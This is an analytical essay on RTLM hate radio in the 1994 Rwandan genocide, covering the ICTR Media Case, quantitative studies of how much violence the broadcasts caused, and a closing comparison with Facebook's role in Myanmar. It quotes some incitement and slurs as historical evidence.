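# Hate radio in the 1994 Rwandan genocide as a precedent for media-driven atrocity

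## The station, the verdicts and the first doubts, 1993 to 2007

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) was a semi-private radio station in Rwanda. Hardliners from the country's Hutu majority ran it from July 1993 to July 1994, and during the 1994 genocide its presenters urged Hutu listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. An international court convicted two of its founders, and RTLM became the standard example of media causing mass killing. The court established that some of the broadcasts incited genocide, but for about a decade hardly anyone systematically studied how many killings resulted from them, or how.

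### The war and the genocide

Hutu and Tutsi speak the same language and lived as neighbours. Under Belgian colonial rule a Tutsi elite ranked above a mostly Hutu peasantry, although many Tutsi were just as poor. A Hutu revolution in 1959 ended that elite's dominance, and raids by exiled Tutsi guerrillas then gave the new state a pretext for pogroms. Darryl Li's *Echoes of violence* (2004), which is based partly on interviews with Rwandan prisoners and farmers, cites an estimate of up to 20,000 Tutsi dead and 300,000 refugees by 1967. On 1 October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up largely of Tutsi exiles, invaded and began a civil war. The government treated Tutsi inside the country as suspected accomplices. In 1993 the government and the RPF signed the Arusha peace accords, which Hutu hardliners denounced as a betrayal.

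On 6 April 1994, attackers whose identity is still disputed shot down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana. Hardliners in the army and the ruling party, the MRND, took control of the state, killed their political rivals and began exterminating the Tutsi. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus estimates that at least 500,000 people were killed, most of them in April. Other counts exceed 800,000. The killing ended in July, when the RPF won the war.

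Soldiers and party militias led the killing. The MRND's militia, the Interahamwe, and the militia of a smaller extremist party, the Coalition pour la Défense de la République (CDR), set up roadblocks to find and kill Tutsi. Local officials and violent young men then went from house to house recruiting ordinary Hutu men. By Li's account, farmers, teachers and clergy took part, often in crews that rotated on a set schedule through roadblock duty, night patrols and searches. The killing started at once in some regions and only after two weeks or more in others. Researchers later used this difference in timing as one of the main ways to test the radio's effect.

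### The station and its listeners

Two men led RTLM: Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian who had run the state information office, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer in the foreign ministry and a founder of the CDR. In *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al.* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), the United Nations court for the genocide, found that MRND members owned most of the station and that President Habyarimana was its largest shareholder. Even so, the station was not simply a government mouthpiece. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, wrote to RTLM in October 1993 to complain about its broadcasts and twice summoned its managers, and presenters mocked him on air. He was preparing a case against the station for the cabinet when he and his family were murdered on 7 April 1994.

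State-controlled Radio Rwanda had been on the air since 1962. It broadcast national history, farming advice and calls to work harder, and during the war many listeners came to suspect that it was holding back bad news. One prisoner told Li that on the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM gave the news. A power struggle inside the state station then paralysed it for the first weeks of the genocide. But Radio Rwanda had itself broadcast a forged document about a plot to assassinate Hutu leaders in March 1992, when Nahimana, who then oversaw the station, overruled his editors. Around the same time, Hutu attackers killed hundreds of Tutsi civilians in the Bugesera region.

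RTLM's presenters joked, used street language, played good music and interviewed farmers. Kantano Habimana, the favourite, talked as if his audience were in the room. Noël Hitimana had spent years on Radio Rwanda greeting villages and individual listeners by name at dawn, and he kept the habit at RTLM. Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian, had barely worked as a journalist and knew no Kinyarwanda, the national language, but both prisoners and survivors told Li that a white man's voice made the station seem strong. RTLM also aired an interview with a senior RPF official, after a long and insulting introduction, and retracted some false denunciations, which made its claim to tell only the truth more credible. The entertainment may have mattered less than most accounts suggest. Li's interviewees rarely mentioned it unless he asked, and those who attributed the station's appeal to its style were educated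 and mainly Tutsi.

Before 6 April the broadcasts stereotyped Tutsi, attacked the Arusha Accords and named some individuals as enemies. The ICTR's trial judges found that the broadcasts grew more virulent after that date and called openly for the extermination of the Tutsi. On 4 June Habimana said the enemy belonged to one ethnic group, and told listeners to check a person's height and look at his small nose "and then break it".

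Discussions of the radio's "effect" conflate four things the presenters did. The best known is dehumanisation. They called Tutsi *inyenzi* (cockroaches), a word they also used for RPF fighters, which gave Tutsi civilians and enemy soldiers the same name. If dehumanisation was the main way the radio led to violence, it should have worked slowly, by changing what people believed about their neighbours over the months before April.

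The presenters also described killing as self-defence, claiming that the RPF was coming to undo the 1959 revolution. They called it "work", after the compulsory communal labour that every Rwandan knew, and sometimes "civil defence". On 5 June Ruggiu called on the young to come and work with their army to defend the country. Presenters also attributed gruesome acts to Tutsi to hint at what Hutu should do to them. These appeals could move listeners through fear alone, even if they hated no one.

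The broadcasts also suggested who would face punishment. When a man at a roadblock told Habimana on air that he and his companions had killed five *inyenzi*, Habimana encouraged them to keep it up. He then asked whether they could name RTLM's presenters and remarked that people who could not evidently disliked the station. Listeners could conclude that killers had nothing to fear from the authorities. The threat to those who held back was mostly implied. Habimana told men at the roadblocks that the enemy was among them, and a mason recalled to Li that some people opposed RTLM but lacked the strength to say so in public. Such broadcasts can influence people who believe none of the propaganda, because they change what those people expect others to do to them.

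Finally, the presenters named and located targets. A few days before the genocide, Hitimana "saluted" the opposition journalist Joseph Mudatsikira on air and joked about his death; Mudatsikira was murdered within days. In another case Li cites, RTLM broadcast the number plate of a red van "full of accomplices", and men at a checkpoint stopped it the same day and executed the Hutu dissidents inside. The trial judges also found that broadcasts coaxed Tutsi out of hiding and then directed killers towards them. In these cases the killings can be traced to broadcasts, but this evidence covers only the people whom the presenters singled out.

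### The request to jam the signal

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers, pleaded for outside help to silence the station. He later wrote that radio in Rwanda was "akin to the voice of God". The Nation reports that in Washington, Prudence Bushnell, the deputy assistant secretary of state for African affairs, pressed for a military aircraft to jam the frequencies. She had reason to believe in radio's influence, because a few weeks earlier she had broadcast an appeal in neighbouring Burundi and a woman had thanked her the next day for a night without deaths.

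Government lawyers answered that interfering with radio frequencies was illegal. The Pentagon objected that Rwanda's hills would weaken a jamming signal and that the only suitable aircraft cost $8,500 an hour. A senior defence official told Bushnell, "Radios don't kill people. People kill people." The United States did not jam the broadcasts, and the refusal became a symbol of its indifference to the genocide.

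The price looks trivial beside the death toll, so the refusal is hard to defend on grounds of cost. But Straus told The Nation that jamming might have delayed the violence without changing the outcome, because the men who organised the killing could call on soldiers, militias and local officials. Bushnell herself now thinks she was naive. Even if Straus is right about the genocide as a whole, jamming might have saved some of the people named on air in Kigali, the capital, where attacks did follow the broadcast of names and addresses.

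### The Media Case

The ICTR tried Nahimana and Barayagwiza together with Hassan Ngeze, the editor of the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. On 3 December 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, direct and public incitement to commit genocide, and the crimes against humanity of persecution and extermination. They sentenced Nahimana and Ngeze to life in prison and Barayagwiza to 35 years.

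The ICTR's trial judges found a specific causal connection, "to varying degrees", between RTLM's broadcasts and the deaths of people the station had named. For the genocide as a whole, they reasoned more broadly that media can cause killings only through the people who carry them out, and that this does not reduce the media's share of causation. The defence argued that the president's death had set off the massacres. The judges accepted that the crash that killed him was the trigger, but held that RTLM, *Kangura* and the CDR were "the bullets in the gun", and that the killing resulted "at least in part" from their common message. This is a weak answer to the question of how much the radio did, because it treats a radio station, a newspaper and a party with its own militia as one cause, and "in part" covers almost any fraction.

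The appeal judges were stricter about dates and individual responsibility. In the ICTR's *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), they held that the tribunal could punish only conduct from 1994. They concluded that no programme broadcast between 1 January and 6 April of that year directly incited genocide, and that the trial judges could not find beyond reasonable doubt that any broadcast before 6 April had contributed significantly to the killings. For the period after 6 April, they upheld the findings that certain programmes directly and publicly incited genocide and that the broadcasts contributed significantly to acts of genocide. They overturned the finding that *Kangura* had also contributed significantly to such acts, but judged that some of its 1994 articles amounted to incitement.

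The appeal court also overturned Nahimana's genocide conviction, because no evidence showed that he took an active part in the later broadcasts. It upheld his incitement conviction on a different basis, superior responsibility, because he had the power to stop or punish his staff and did not use it. He had shown this power in late June or early July, when he stepped in to end the station's attacks on Dallaire. The judges doubted that Barayagwiza still controlled the journalists after 6 April, so they threw out his convictions that rested on RTLM. He remained guilty of instigating genocide through his orders to militiamen at roadblocks. The court also rejected the conspiracy charge, as *UN Appeals Court Rules Out Genocide Conspiracy in 'Media Case'* (2007) reports. It set new sentences of 30 years for Nahimana, 32 for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze.

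Much of the confusion about what the verdicts prove comes from the similarity between the words "incitement" and "instigation". Incitement to genocide is the crime of directly and publicly urging it. The offence is complete as soon as the words are broadcast or spoken in public, and the ICTR's appeal judges stated that a court can punish it even if no act of genocide results. This allows speakers to be prosecuted before anyone dies. Hate speech that stops short of directly urging genocide does not qualify, but ambiguous words can if the audience would have understood them in context as a call to kill. Instigation is a way of being guilty of the genocide itself, and it requires proof that the words contributed significantly to killings that took place.

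An incitement conviction does not include a finding that anyone died because of a broadcast. The finding that RTLM's later broadcasts "contributed significantly" does concern cause and effect, and the appeal judges let it stand. But a station might meet that threshold whether it was responsible for a few hundred deaths or a hundred thousand.

The later trial of Félicien Kabuga, whom prosecutors described as president of RTLM's founding committee, might have added evidence. He was a fugitive for more than two decades until French police arrested him in 2020. His trial opened in The Hague in September 2022 before the tribunal's successor, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), on charges that included genocide and incitement. The judges heard 24 prosecution witnesses in court, found him unfit to stand trial in June 2023 and halted the trial indefinitely that September.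 He died in custody on 16 May 2026. Four days later the court closed the case without a verdict, as the IRMCT's *Termination of Proceedings in the Case Against Félicien Kabuga* (2026) records.

### Straus's challenge

By then the strong view of RTLM's influence had long been challenged. Straus's *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), like the shorter version he prepared for a workshop at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, examines whether the broadcasts explain the onset of violence and whether they turned ordinary citizens into killers. Straus observed that writers on Rwanda had mostly quoted the transcripts and assumed the effect. They wrote as if radio could inject ideas straight into listeners, a model that researchers on political communication had largely abandoned.

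The first doubt was about how many Rwandans heard RTLM. United Nations figures suggest that fewer than one in ten owned a radio, though people listened in groups. A radio technician testified at the Media Case that RTLM had a 100-watt transmitter covering Kigali and a few areas to the south and east, and a weaker one on Mount Muhe in the west. If he was right, people in large parts of the country where the genocide took place could not hear the station. Li disagrees. He says RTLM reached more or less the whole country from early 1994, and quotes a prisoner who called any farmer who denied listening a liar. Nobody had settled this important point by 2007.

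Straus had no reliable map of the radio signal, so he compared four guesses at its coverage with the dates when killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes, or local districts.

| Assumed reach of RTLM | What should follow if radio set off the killing | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Killing starts everywhere at once | Starting dates differ by region |
| Kigali and its surroundings | Early killing there | Early, middle and late starts |
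| The technician's account | Early killing near the two transmitters | Mostly early starts, but equally early ones in many places outside |
| Kigali and flatter, lower land | Early killing in the lowlands | Early or middling starts in the highest prefectures; every pattern in the lowest |

This is good evidence against the idea that a broadcast was enough to start the killing, but weaker evidence against a partial effect. A nationwide signal could have made violence worse everywhere while local politics determined when it began. The technician's map also fits the early dates fairly well, though Straus has a rival explanation for them, since killing also began early where the dead president's party was strong.

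Straus counted inflammatory terms in 34 transcripts, covering about 2,070 minutes of airtime. The most virulent material came from mid-May onwards, after most of the victims were dead, and many of the broadcasts quoted in the 2003 judgment also date from then. But only four of the transcripts come from the first month of the genocide and eleven are undated, so the sample is too thin to establish that the station was restrained in April. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying "Radio Machete"*, later criticised research on the broadcasts in general for convenience sampling, relying on translations and studying RTLM alone. Straus's count of targeted attacks is more convincing. The judgment lists about ten cases in which violence followed the naming of a person or place, and he points out that even 200 would be a tiny part of the total violence.

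His most original evidence was a 2002 survey of 210 sentenced and self-confessed perpetrators, drawn at random in 15 prisons. None named the radio when he asked for the most important reason they took part, though about 15 percent of the 176 who answered a direct question said it had led them to join the attacks. Most described a visit or a meeting at which an official, a local notable or a group of armed men told them to come along. The minority who blamed the radio were more often leaders and had committed more violence. The survey cannot show whether they became more violent because they listened or tuned in because they already held the views it broadcast.

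Straus concluded that the radio's effects were "marginal and conditional", with "conditional" meaning limited to certain people or circumstances. In Rwanda the circumstances were a civil war, a state able to mobilise people in every village and a long history of sorting them by ethnicity. In that setting, he argued, RTLM set off some attacks in and around Kigali, encouraged men already inclined to violence and showed local elites that the hardliners were winning, which made it harder for moderates to hold out. He offered the last of these effects as a hypothesis, and his data test it least.

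Imprisoned killers have reason to shift blame when they explain their motives. But the radio would have been as convenient an excuse as "the authorities", and few of them used it, so their answers carry some weight. They are also well placed to say who recruited them at their door, but they cannot know why the recruiter came or whether he would have come without the broadcasts.

Li's fieldwork shows that the broadcasts also reached people indirectly. A neighbour described a militiaman called Hakiri, who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio at his ear, then climbed down and gathered people to tell them what he had heard. Officials and educated villagers explained Ruggiu's French monologues to those who could not follow them. Crowds of up to a hundred listened outdoors and used the news to plan the next day's "work". A man recruited by someone like Hakiri could truthfully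 tell a researcher that the radio had not moved him. The same stories also weaken the claim that the station was all-powerful, since its message travelled through people who chose to pass it on and who embellished or garbled it. Charles Mironko interviewed perpetrators about RTLM's influence in the countryside. Straus reports that he likewise concluded that the media had some effect but could not by themselves account for the mobilisation of citizens.

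Li talked to about 30 prisoners and 60 farmers through interpreters, and he admits that he could not win the trust such work needs. Neither he nor Straus could compare places that received the signal with similar places that did not, so more interviews of the same kind would not have settled the dispute. Later researchers attempted that comparison, and the best-known estimate is that RTLM was responsible for about 10 percent of participation.

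## Measuring how much violence the radio caused, 2009 to 2024

Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so one village could receive RTLM while a similar village nearby could not. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa 2009) used this variation to estimate that the station caused about 9 percent of the violence and at least 45,000 deaths. The same economist's published revision, also titled *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014), put the share at 9.9 percent of participation, the figure most people now know.

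### Hills as an experiment

RTLM had two transmitters. The Rwandan broadcasting agency's records list a 1,000-watt one on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and a 100-watt one in Kigali, but the technician at the Media Case had described the Mount Muhe transmitter as the weaker of the two. Yanagizawa-Drott used the specifications, a digital terrain map and engineering software to predict signal strength for every 90-metre square of the country. A village's radio coverage is the share of its area where the predicted signal was strong enough for a normal receiver. The average village had 18.5 percent coverage, far less than Li's claim that the station reached more or less the whole country would suggest.

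The "villages" are administrative sectors with about 4,850 inhabitants each. Rwanda had 1,513 of them, and 1,065 had usable data. Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of Gacaca prosecutions, which averaged 389 per village. He calls the prosecutions of organisers and militia members "militia violence" and those of ordinary civilians "individual violence".

A simple comparison of villages with good and bad reception would be misleading, because RTLM's founders chose where to put the transmitters. One was on Mount Muhe, in a region with few Tutsi that was a political base of the hardliners. Reception was better in the north, where there were fewer Tutsi to attack and where the RPF was advancing, so the comparison would most likely hide an effect of the broadcasts on violence.

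Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages only with others in the same commune, which removes the effect of anything a whole commune shared, such as its mayor. The analysis also adjusts for distance to the transmitter and for the village's altitude and ruggedness. The remaining differences in coverage come mostly from whether a hilltop stands between the village and the transmitter, which should have nothing to do with how ready the villagers were to kill. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether these differences were linked to population, density, slope, or distance to towns, roads and the border, and found no statistically significant links.

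The regression is:

log(h) = βr + X′π + γ + ε

h is the number of people prosecuted in a village, plus one because zero has no logarithm, and r is the village's radio coverage, from 0 to 1. X contains the adjustments for distance and terrain, π is their weights, γ is a constant for each commune, and ε is the unexplained variation. β, the quantity of interest, is the effect of a village's own reception.

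For all violence, β was between 0.484 and 0.526, depending on the adjustments. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a fully covered village had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than one with no coverage. But half of the villages had coverage of 10 percent or less, and only 104 of the 1,065 had 50 percent or more. A typical difference in coverage between villages (one standard deviation, or 22.5 percentage points) corresponded to 12 to 13 percent more prosecutions.

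The estimate is also imprecise. The lower coefficient has a standard error of 0.235, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of full coverage runs from about 2 percent more prosecutions to about 157 percent more. The data only narrowly support an effect above zero, and its size remains very uncertain.

### From villages to a national figure

To get a national total, Yanagizawa-Drott used the regressions to calculate how many people the courts would have prosecuted if no village had received RTLM. He subtracted that number from the actual number prosecuted to get the violence he attributed to the station.

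| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Estimate without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,300 | 54,800 | 22,400 | 29.0% |
| Individual | 432,600 | 404,200 | 28,300 | 6.5% |
| Total | 509,800 | 459,100 | 50,700 | 9.9% |

About 6,000 of the 22,400 militia cases come from reception in the village where the violence took place, and the other 16,000 or so come from spillover. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had good coverage, whatever their own reception. Coverage in villages farther away had no detectable effect, and there was no significant spillover for individual violence.

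Killers' accounts make this pattern plausible. Some told the French journalist Jean Hatzfeld that militia reinforcements drove in from surrounding areas, led the bigger operations and pushed the locals hard. The recruiters whom Straus's interviewees described could likewise have carried the station's influence into places its broadcasts never reached.

Errors in measuring a village's radio reception could in principle produce a false spillover, because neighbours' coverage partly indicates the village's true coverage. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that such errors would yield a spillover coefficient of about 0.16, far below the estimated 2.04. A weakness that is harder to dismiss is that commune, location, terrain and a village's own coverage together account for about 96 percent of the differences in neighbours' coverage, so nearly a third of the national total depends on the remaining 4 percent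 or so.

The individual cases make up more than half of the total, and the evidence for them is also weak. Their coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level, so its 95 percent range includes zero. Yanagizawa-Drott reports a standard deviation of about 21,000 for the national estimate. This implies a range of roughly 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2 to 18 percent of participation, which people who quote "10 percent" seldom mention.

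The figure counts people prosecuted, not people killed. Yanagizawa-Drott converts 51,000 prosecutions into about 50,000 deaths by assuming that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, and calls this assumption speculative. The true number of deaths could be higher or lower. Militias probably did most of the killing, and the estimated effect on them was much larger, so the station's share of deaths might exceed 10 percent. But attackers usually came in groups, with an average size of 116 in an earlier study by Straus, so an additional attacker did not necessarily mean an additional death.

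The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed if RTLM had been silenced. The hardliners might have found another outlet, a possibility that Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges but leaves out. Comparing villages also cannot detect an effect that was the same everywhere, for instance if broadcasts persuaded officials in Kigali to send orders to every commune.

Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a short post about the early version, raises Straus's argument that hate radio matters only in a setting that is already violent. Every village in the data was in such a setting, so differences between them cannot show whether he was right. The 10 percent measures, at most, what the radio added to a genocide that a government at war was already organising, not what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

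### Whether the propaganda was responsible

Villages with good RTLM reception might have had more prosecutions because they had access to radio, whatever it broadcast. To test this, Yanagizawa-Drott ran the same analysis for Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme. Radio Rwanda's coverage had no significant effect on prosecutions, and RTLM's effect remained when the regression included both stations. The test also addresses the possibility that Radio Rwanda, which belonged to the new Tutsi-led government after the genocide, encouraged witnesses to come forward.

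This result is reassuring but not decisive. Radio Rwanda covered 86 percent of the average village, so there was less variation in coverage from which to estimate its effect. With both stations included, Radio Rwanda's estimated effect on total violence is almost exactly zero, but the 95 percent range reaches 0.54, nearly as high as the estimate of 0.56 for RTLM. Simply having radio could therefore still have had a sizeable effect.

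The second check uses a household survey from 1999 and 2000 instead of court records. Women in 332 villages reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were more common where RTLM coverage was higher, but only among households that had lived in the same village during the genocide. The link was mainly for sons, which fits with the killers targeting males more often. The survey includes deaths from other causes and leaves out families with no surviving mother, but the result is still valuable evidence because biased prosecutions cannot explain it.

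The effect of full coverage on total violence was also about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. Schooling could have had the opposite effect, because Rwandan schools had taught an ethnic version of history that might have made pupils more receptive to RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the effect was smaller because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. However, Nyseth Brehm (2017), in *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, found more killing overall in communes with higher levels of education.

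RTLM also had a weaker effect on individual violence, but not on militia violence, where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population. Ordinary people may have thought it riskier to attack a larger group, while better-armed militias had less reason to worry.

### Coverage and listening

The most detailed criticism of the 10 percent estimate is Gordon Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), which used data and code that Yanagizawa-Drott supplied. Danning worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation with an obvious interest in evidence that speech does not cause violence, but his paper raises a serious problem.

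Danning argues that signal coverage is a poor measure of how much people listened. Studies from Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying portable radios to work in the fields, and Danning suspects that Rwandans did the same and gathered in the evening wherever reception was good. Rwandans also listened in bars, markets and other people's houses, and they farmed slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. In one commune, the signal reached about 5 percent of Vumbi and 13 percent of nearby Kibingo, but if the inhabitants of both spent their days on high ground, they may have heard the same amount of RTLM. Danning also cites the militiaman with a radio on his shop roof, who presumably climbed up because reception below was bad.

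One of the supporting arguments fails. Danning finds it suspicious that 34 percent of households owned a radio when only about 20 percent of the population could receive RTLM. But the ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before the station existed, so people had not bought those radios to listen to it.

The broader point is sound, but it does not necessarily make the estimate too high. Random errors in measuring listening make the estimated effect smaller than the true one. And if people in villages with no measured coverage heard RTLM anyway, the national calculation leaves out any violence this caused. The estimate would be too high only if the errors followed a pattern that is also related to violence. Danning suggests that resettlement could have produced such a pattern, because the government had moved many families to hillsides or valley bottoms and the local terrain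 may have influenced which they chose. Nobody has shown that this created a false effect.

For his second argument, Danning tested whether RTLM coverage helped predict violence. He repeatedly fitted the model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict violence in the remaining quarter, first with coverage and then without it. He scored the model by the chance that it would correctly identify which of two randomly chosen villages had more participants. The score was 0.644 with coverage and 0.645 without. For militia violence the scores were identical. For individual violence coverage raised the score from 0.635 to 0.641, but the improvement was not significant.

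Danning admits that prediction and causation are different, but argues that a variable that does not improve predictions is less likely to be a cause. FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, written for a general audience, goes further, concluding that radio reception is "unlikely to cause violence".

That does not follow. Most of the difference in violence between villages has nothing to do with the radio, and most differences in coverage are between communes, which the model already accounts for. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's coefficient is exactly right, coverage explains only around half a percent of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained, so adding it would hardly ever change which of two villages ranks higher. A small effect in hundreds of places can still add up to tens of thousands of participants. Danning's test also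 concerns only a village's own coverage, so it does not address the spillover that accounts for most of the militia effect.

The test confirms that the radio's influence was small compared with that of local conditions, and this is consistent with a coefficient only about twice its standard error. But the test cannot distinguish a small effect from none. Danning himself accepts that some broadcasts helped killers find their victims.

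### How many joined and when it began

Nyseth Brehm studied how many people were killed in each of 142 communes, where death tolls ranged from 100 to 55,000. Tolls were higher in communes closer to the centre of the country, in those where the state's agents met strong opposition, and in those where marriage and formal employment were less common. Danning reports that this study used Yanagizawa-Drott's coverage data and found no significant link between radio coverage and killing, even after accounting for radio ownership. However, communes differ from one another in many more ways than neighbouring villages do, so a modest effect is easier to miss when comparing communes. Danning also cites an earlier finding by Nyseth Brehm, from 2014, that violence began sooner in communes with more coverage.

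A decade later the same sociologist, under a new surname, tested both the onset of violence and participation in it. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used new coverage data and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation than earlier studies had. Areas with RTLM coverage were more likely to experience violence immediately, but coverage was not significantly associated with how many people took part, a result that held across numerous versions of the analysis. The researchers suggest that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass, meaning enough willing people in one place to start the killing.

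This directly challenges the 10 percent figure. The findings could be reconciled if the radio influenced when people joined more than whether they joined. The first attackers may have gathered within days in a place with reception, while officials and militias elsewhere may have needed two weeks to recruit a similar number. By July both places would have had the same number of perpetrators, so a count would show no effect.

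Some of Yanagizawa-Drott's results fit this account. Militia violence jumped once a large share of the village could receive the signal, rather than rising steadily with coverage, although the estimates behind this pattern are imprecise. In the 2009 version, he had explained a similar jump by coordination, with people more willing to attack when they knew many others had heard the same call. If so, the broadcasts could have increased violence without changing anyone's opinion of the Tutsi.

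Spillover could also help explain the disagreement. If militiamen who heard RTLM travelled to places that could not receive it, they would have increased violence there too, reducing the difference between places with and without reception. An analysis that ignores such movements could miss a real effect on participation. Militias may also have drawn in civilians. The economist Thorsten Rogall told the American Economic Association that stopping the army and the militias early could have kept the violence from spreading. Yanagizawa-Drott's data, however, show no significant spillover to civilians in neighbouring villages.

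The 2014 estimate may also have been partly a product of chance or of errors in the older data. It was barely distinguishable from zero, so better measurements could easily have removed it. "No significant association" does not mean that the effect was zero, and a contribution of a few percent would be hard to detect with any of these methods. But the newer study gives good reason to stop treating 10 percent as established. The evidence that RTLM hastened the start of the violence is more consistent, but it is also an association, and the hardliners' strongholds may have had both better reception and earlier killing.

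Whether an earlier start led to many more deaths depends on what would have happened during the delay. McDoom (2012), in *Predicting Violence within Genocides*, analysed when killing began in all 145 communes, without considering radio. It started within six days in 56 percent of them, but only after two weeks or more in nearly a third. Each neighbouring commune that was already violent raised the odds of an outbreak by 71 percent, so a broadcast that set off attacks in one place could have hastened them in the next. Only nine communes escaped, all of them under RPF control or in the demilitarised zone when the president died. In most of the others, the RPF arrived too late to prevent the killing from starting. A few more days of calm could have saved people who could flee or who lived close to the RPF's advance, but the RPF was still weeks away from Tutsi in the far south.

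## The comparison with Facebook in Myanmar, 2012 to 2026

Writers who cite RTLM now often compare it with Facebook in Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 members of the Rohingya minority out of the country in 2017 after years of online hatred. Investigators have established who ran much of the hate campaign and how little Facebook did to stop it, but not how much violence it caused. The study closest in method to the Rwandan radio research found no general link between access to Facebook and conflict, with a possible exception around the Rohingya crisis.

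### The Rohingya and the arrival of Facebook

The Rohingya are a Muslim people from Rakhine State, in the west of mostly Buddhist Myanmar. A 1982 citizenship law left most of them stateless, and in 2012 violence between Rakhine Buddhists and Rohingya displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya. On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police posts and an army base. Myanmar's military, the Tatmadaw, responded with a campaign of massacre, rape and arson, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *Myanmar critical hearings in Rohingya genocide case* (2026). According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the International Court of Justice (ICJ)'s later judgment, at least 10,000 people died and about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed.

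Hardly anyone in Myanmar had used the internet before the 2010s. A SIM card could cost thousands of dollars until the government opened the market to foreign companies and the price fell to as little as one dollar. The share of the population online rose from 1 percent in 2011 to at least 40 percent in 2017. Phone shops commonly installed Facebook for their customers, and many people used little else online. A witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that in Myanmar "basically, the Internet is Facebook", but stressed that activists also used the site to promote democracy and counter hate speech. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* says that most users had little experience of judging what they read online, at a time when a Buddhist nationalist movement was organising.

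### Who spread the hatred

Nationalist monks and their followers posted much of the early material. In July 2014 the best known of them, Ashin Wirathu, shared a false accusation that the Muslim owners of a tea shop in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Riots broke out and two men died. As with RTLM's denunciation of the red van, violence followed a specific message almost at once. The rioting subsided after the authorities blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew, though the curfew may have done more than the block to end it.

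Facebook was not the only source of anti-Muslim messages. Government media used *kalar*, a slur for Muslims, in their coverage of the 2012 violence, which makes it hard to separate Facebook's influence from theirs. But Facebook posts were more extreme. In 2018 Reuters found more than 1,000 examples of hate speech on the site, according to the Taipei Times (2021), including posts that called Rohingya and other Muslims dogs, maggots and rapists, and urged people to shoot or exterminate them.

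The military ran part of the campaign in secret. Its staff set up pages that seemed to be about celebrities, beauty or entertainment, then spread propaganda to the audiences they gained. Military intelligence also spread rumours among both Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack, according to *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, by the cyber defence centre CCDCOE. Such rumours rely on fear, as RTLM's talk of self-defence did.

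In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the military's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. The company reported that almost 12 million people followed the pages and accounts it removed, a large number for a country of just over 50 million. Like radio coverage in Rwanda, the figure measures how many people could have received the message, since a follower may never have seen a hateful post.

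Facebook had almost nobody who could read these posts. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the company's content reviewers spoke Burmese. Facebook's software once translated a call to kill every *kalar* in Myanmar as a remark about a rainbow.

The charge that Facebook amplified hatred is more serious than the charge that it neglected moderation, because amplification would mean that its own product helped determine who saw the hatred. Facebook's software ranked posts partly by how likely people were to react to, comment on or share them, and it suggested further pages, groups and videos. A post that made people angry could therefore reach many who had never chosen to follow its author.

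### What the investigators concluded

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN Human Rights Council's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the country, and that social media there meant Facebook. This became the most quoted verdict on the company, but the mission's written report that August was more careful. The report called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described its response as slow and ineffective. It also called for an independent and thorough examination of how far the posts had led to violence. The mission regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar.

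Their longer report, published that September, describes their attempt to use Facebook's complaints system. Users had branded a human rights defender a traitor in a post, and some of the comments called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rules. This is damning evidence about Facebook's moderation, and it shows that named individuals faced danger on the site as they had on RTLM. It does not help to estimate how many people joined the violence because of Facebook.

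Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which consulted about 60 people and concluded that the site had become useful to people seeking to incite violence. When Facebook published the assessment in November 2018, it agreed that it had not been "doing enough" to prevent this. That deserves weight because a company has little reason to confess to a failure it did not commit. But the admission was about the company's efforts, and neither Facebook nor the consultants estimated how much violence better moderation would have prevented.

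Amnesty International made the strongest case against the company, by then renamed Meta, in *Myanmar* (2022). It argued that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence. PBS News noted in *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022) that Meta had long presented Facebook as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused.

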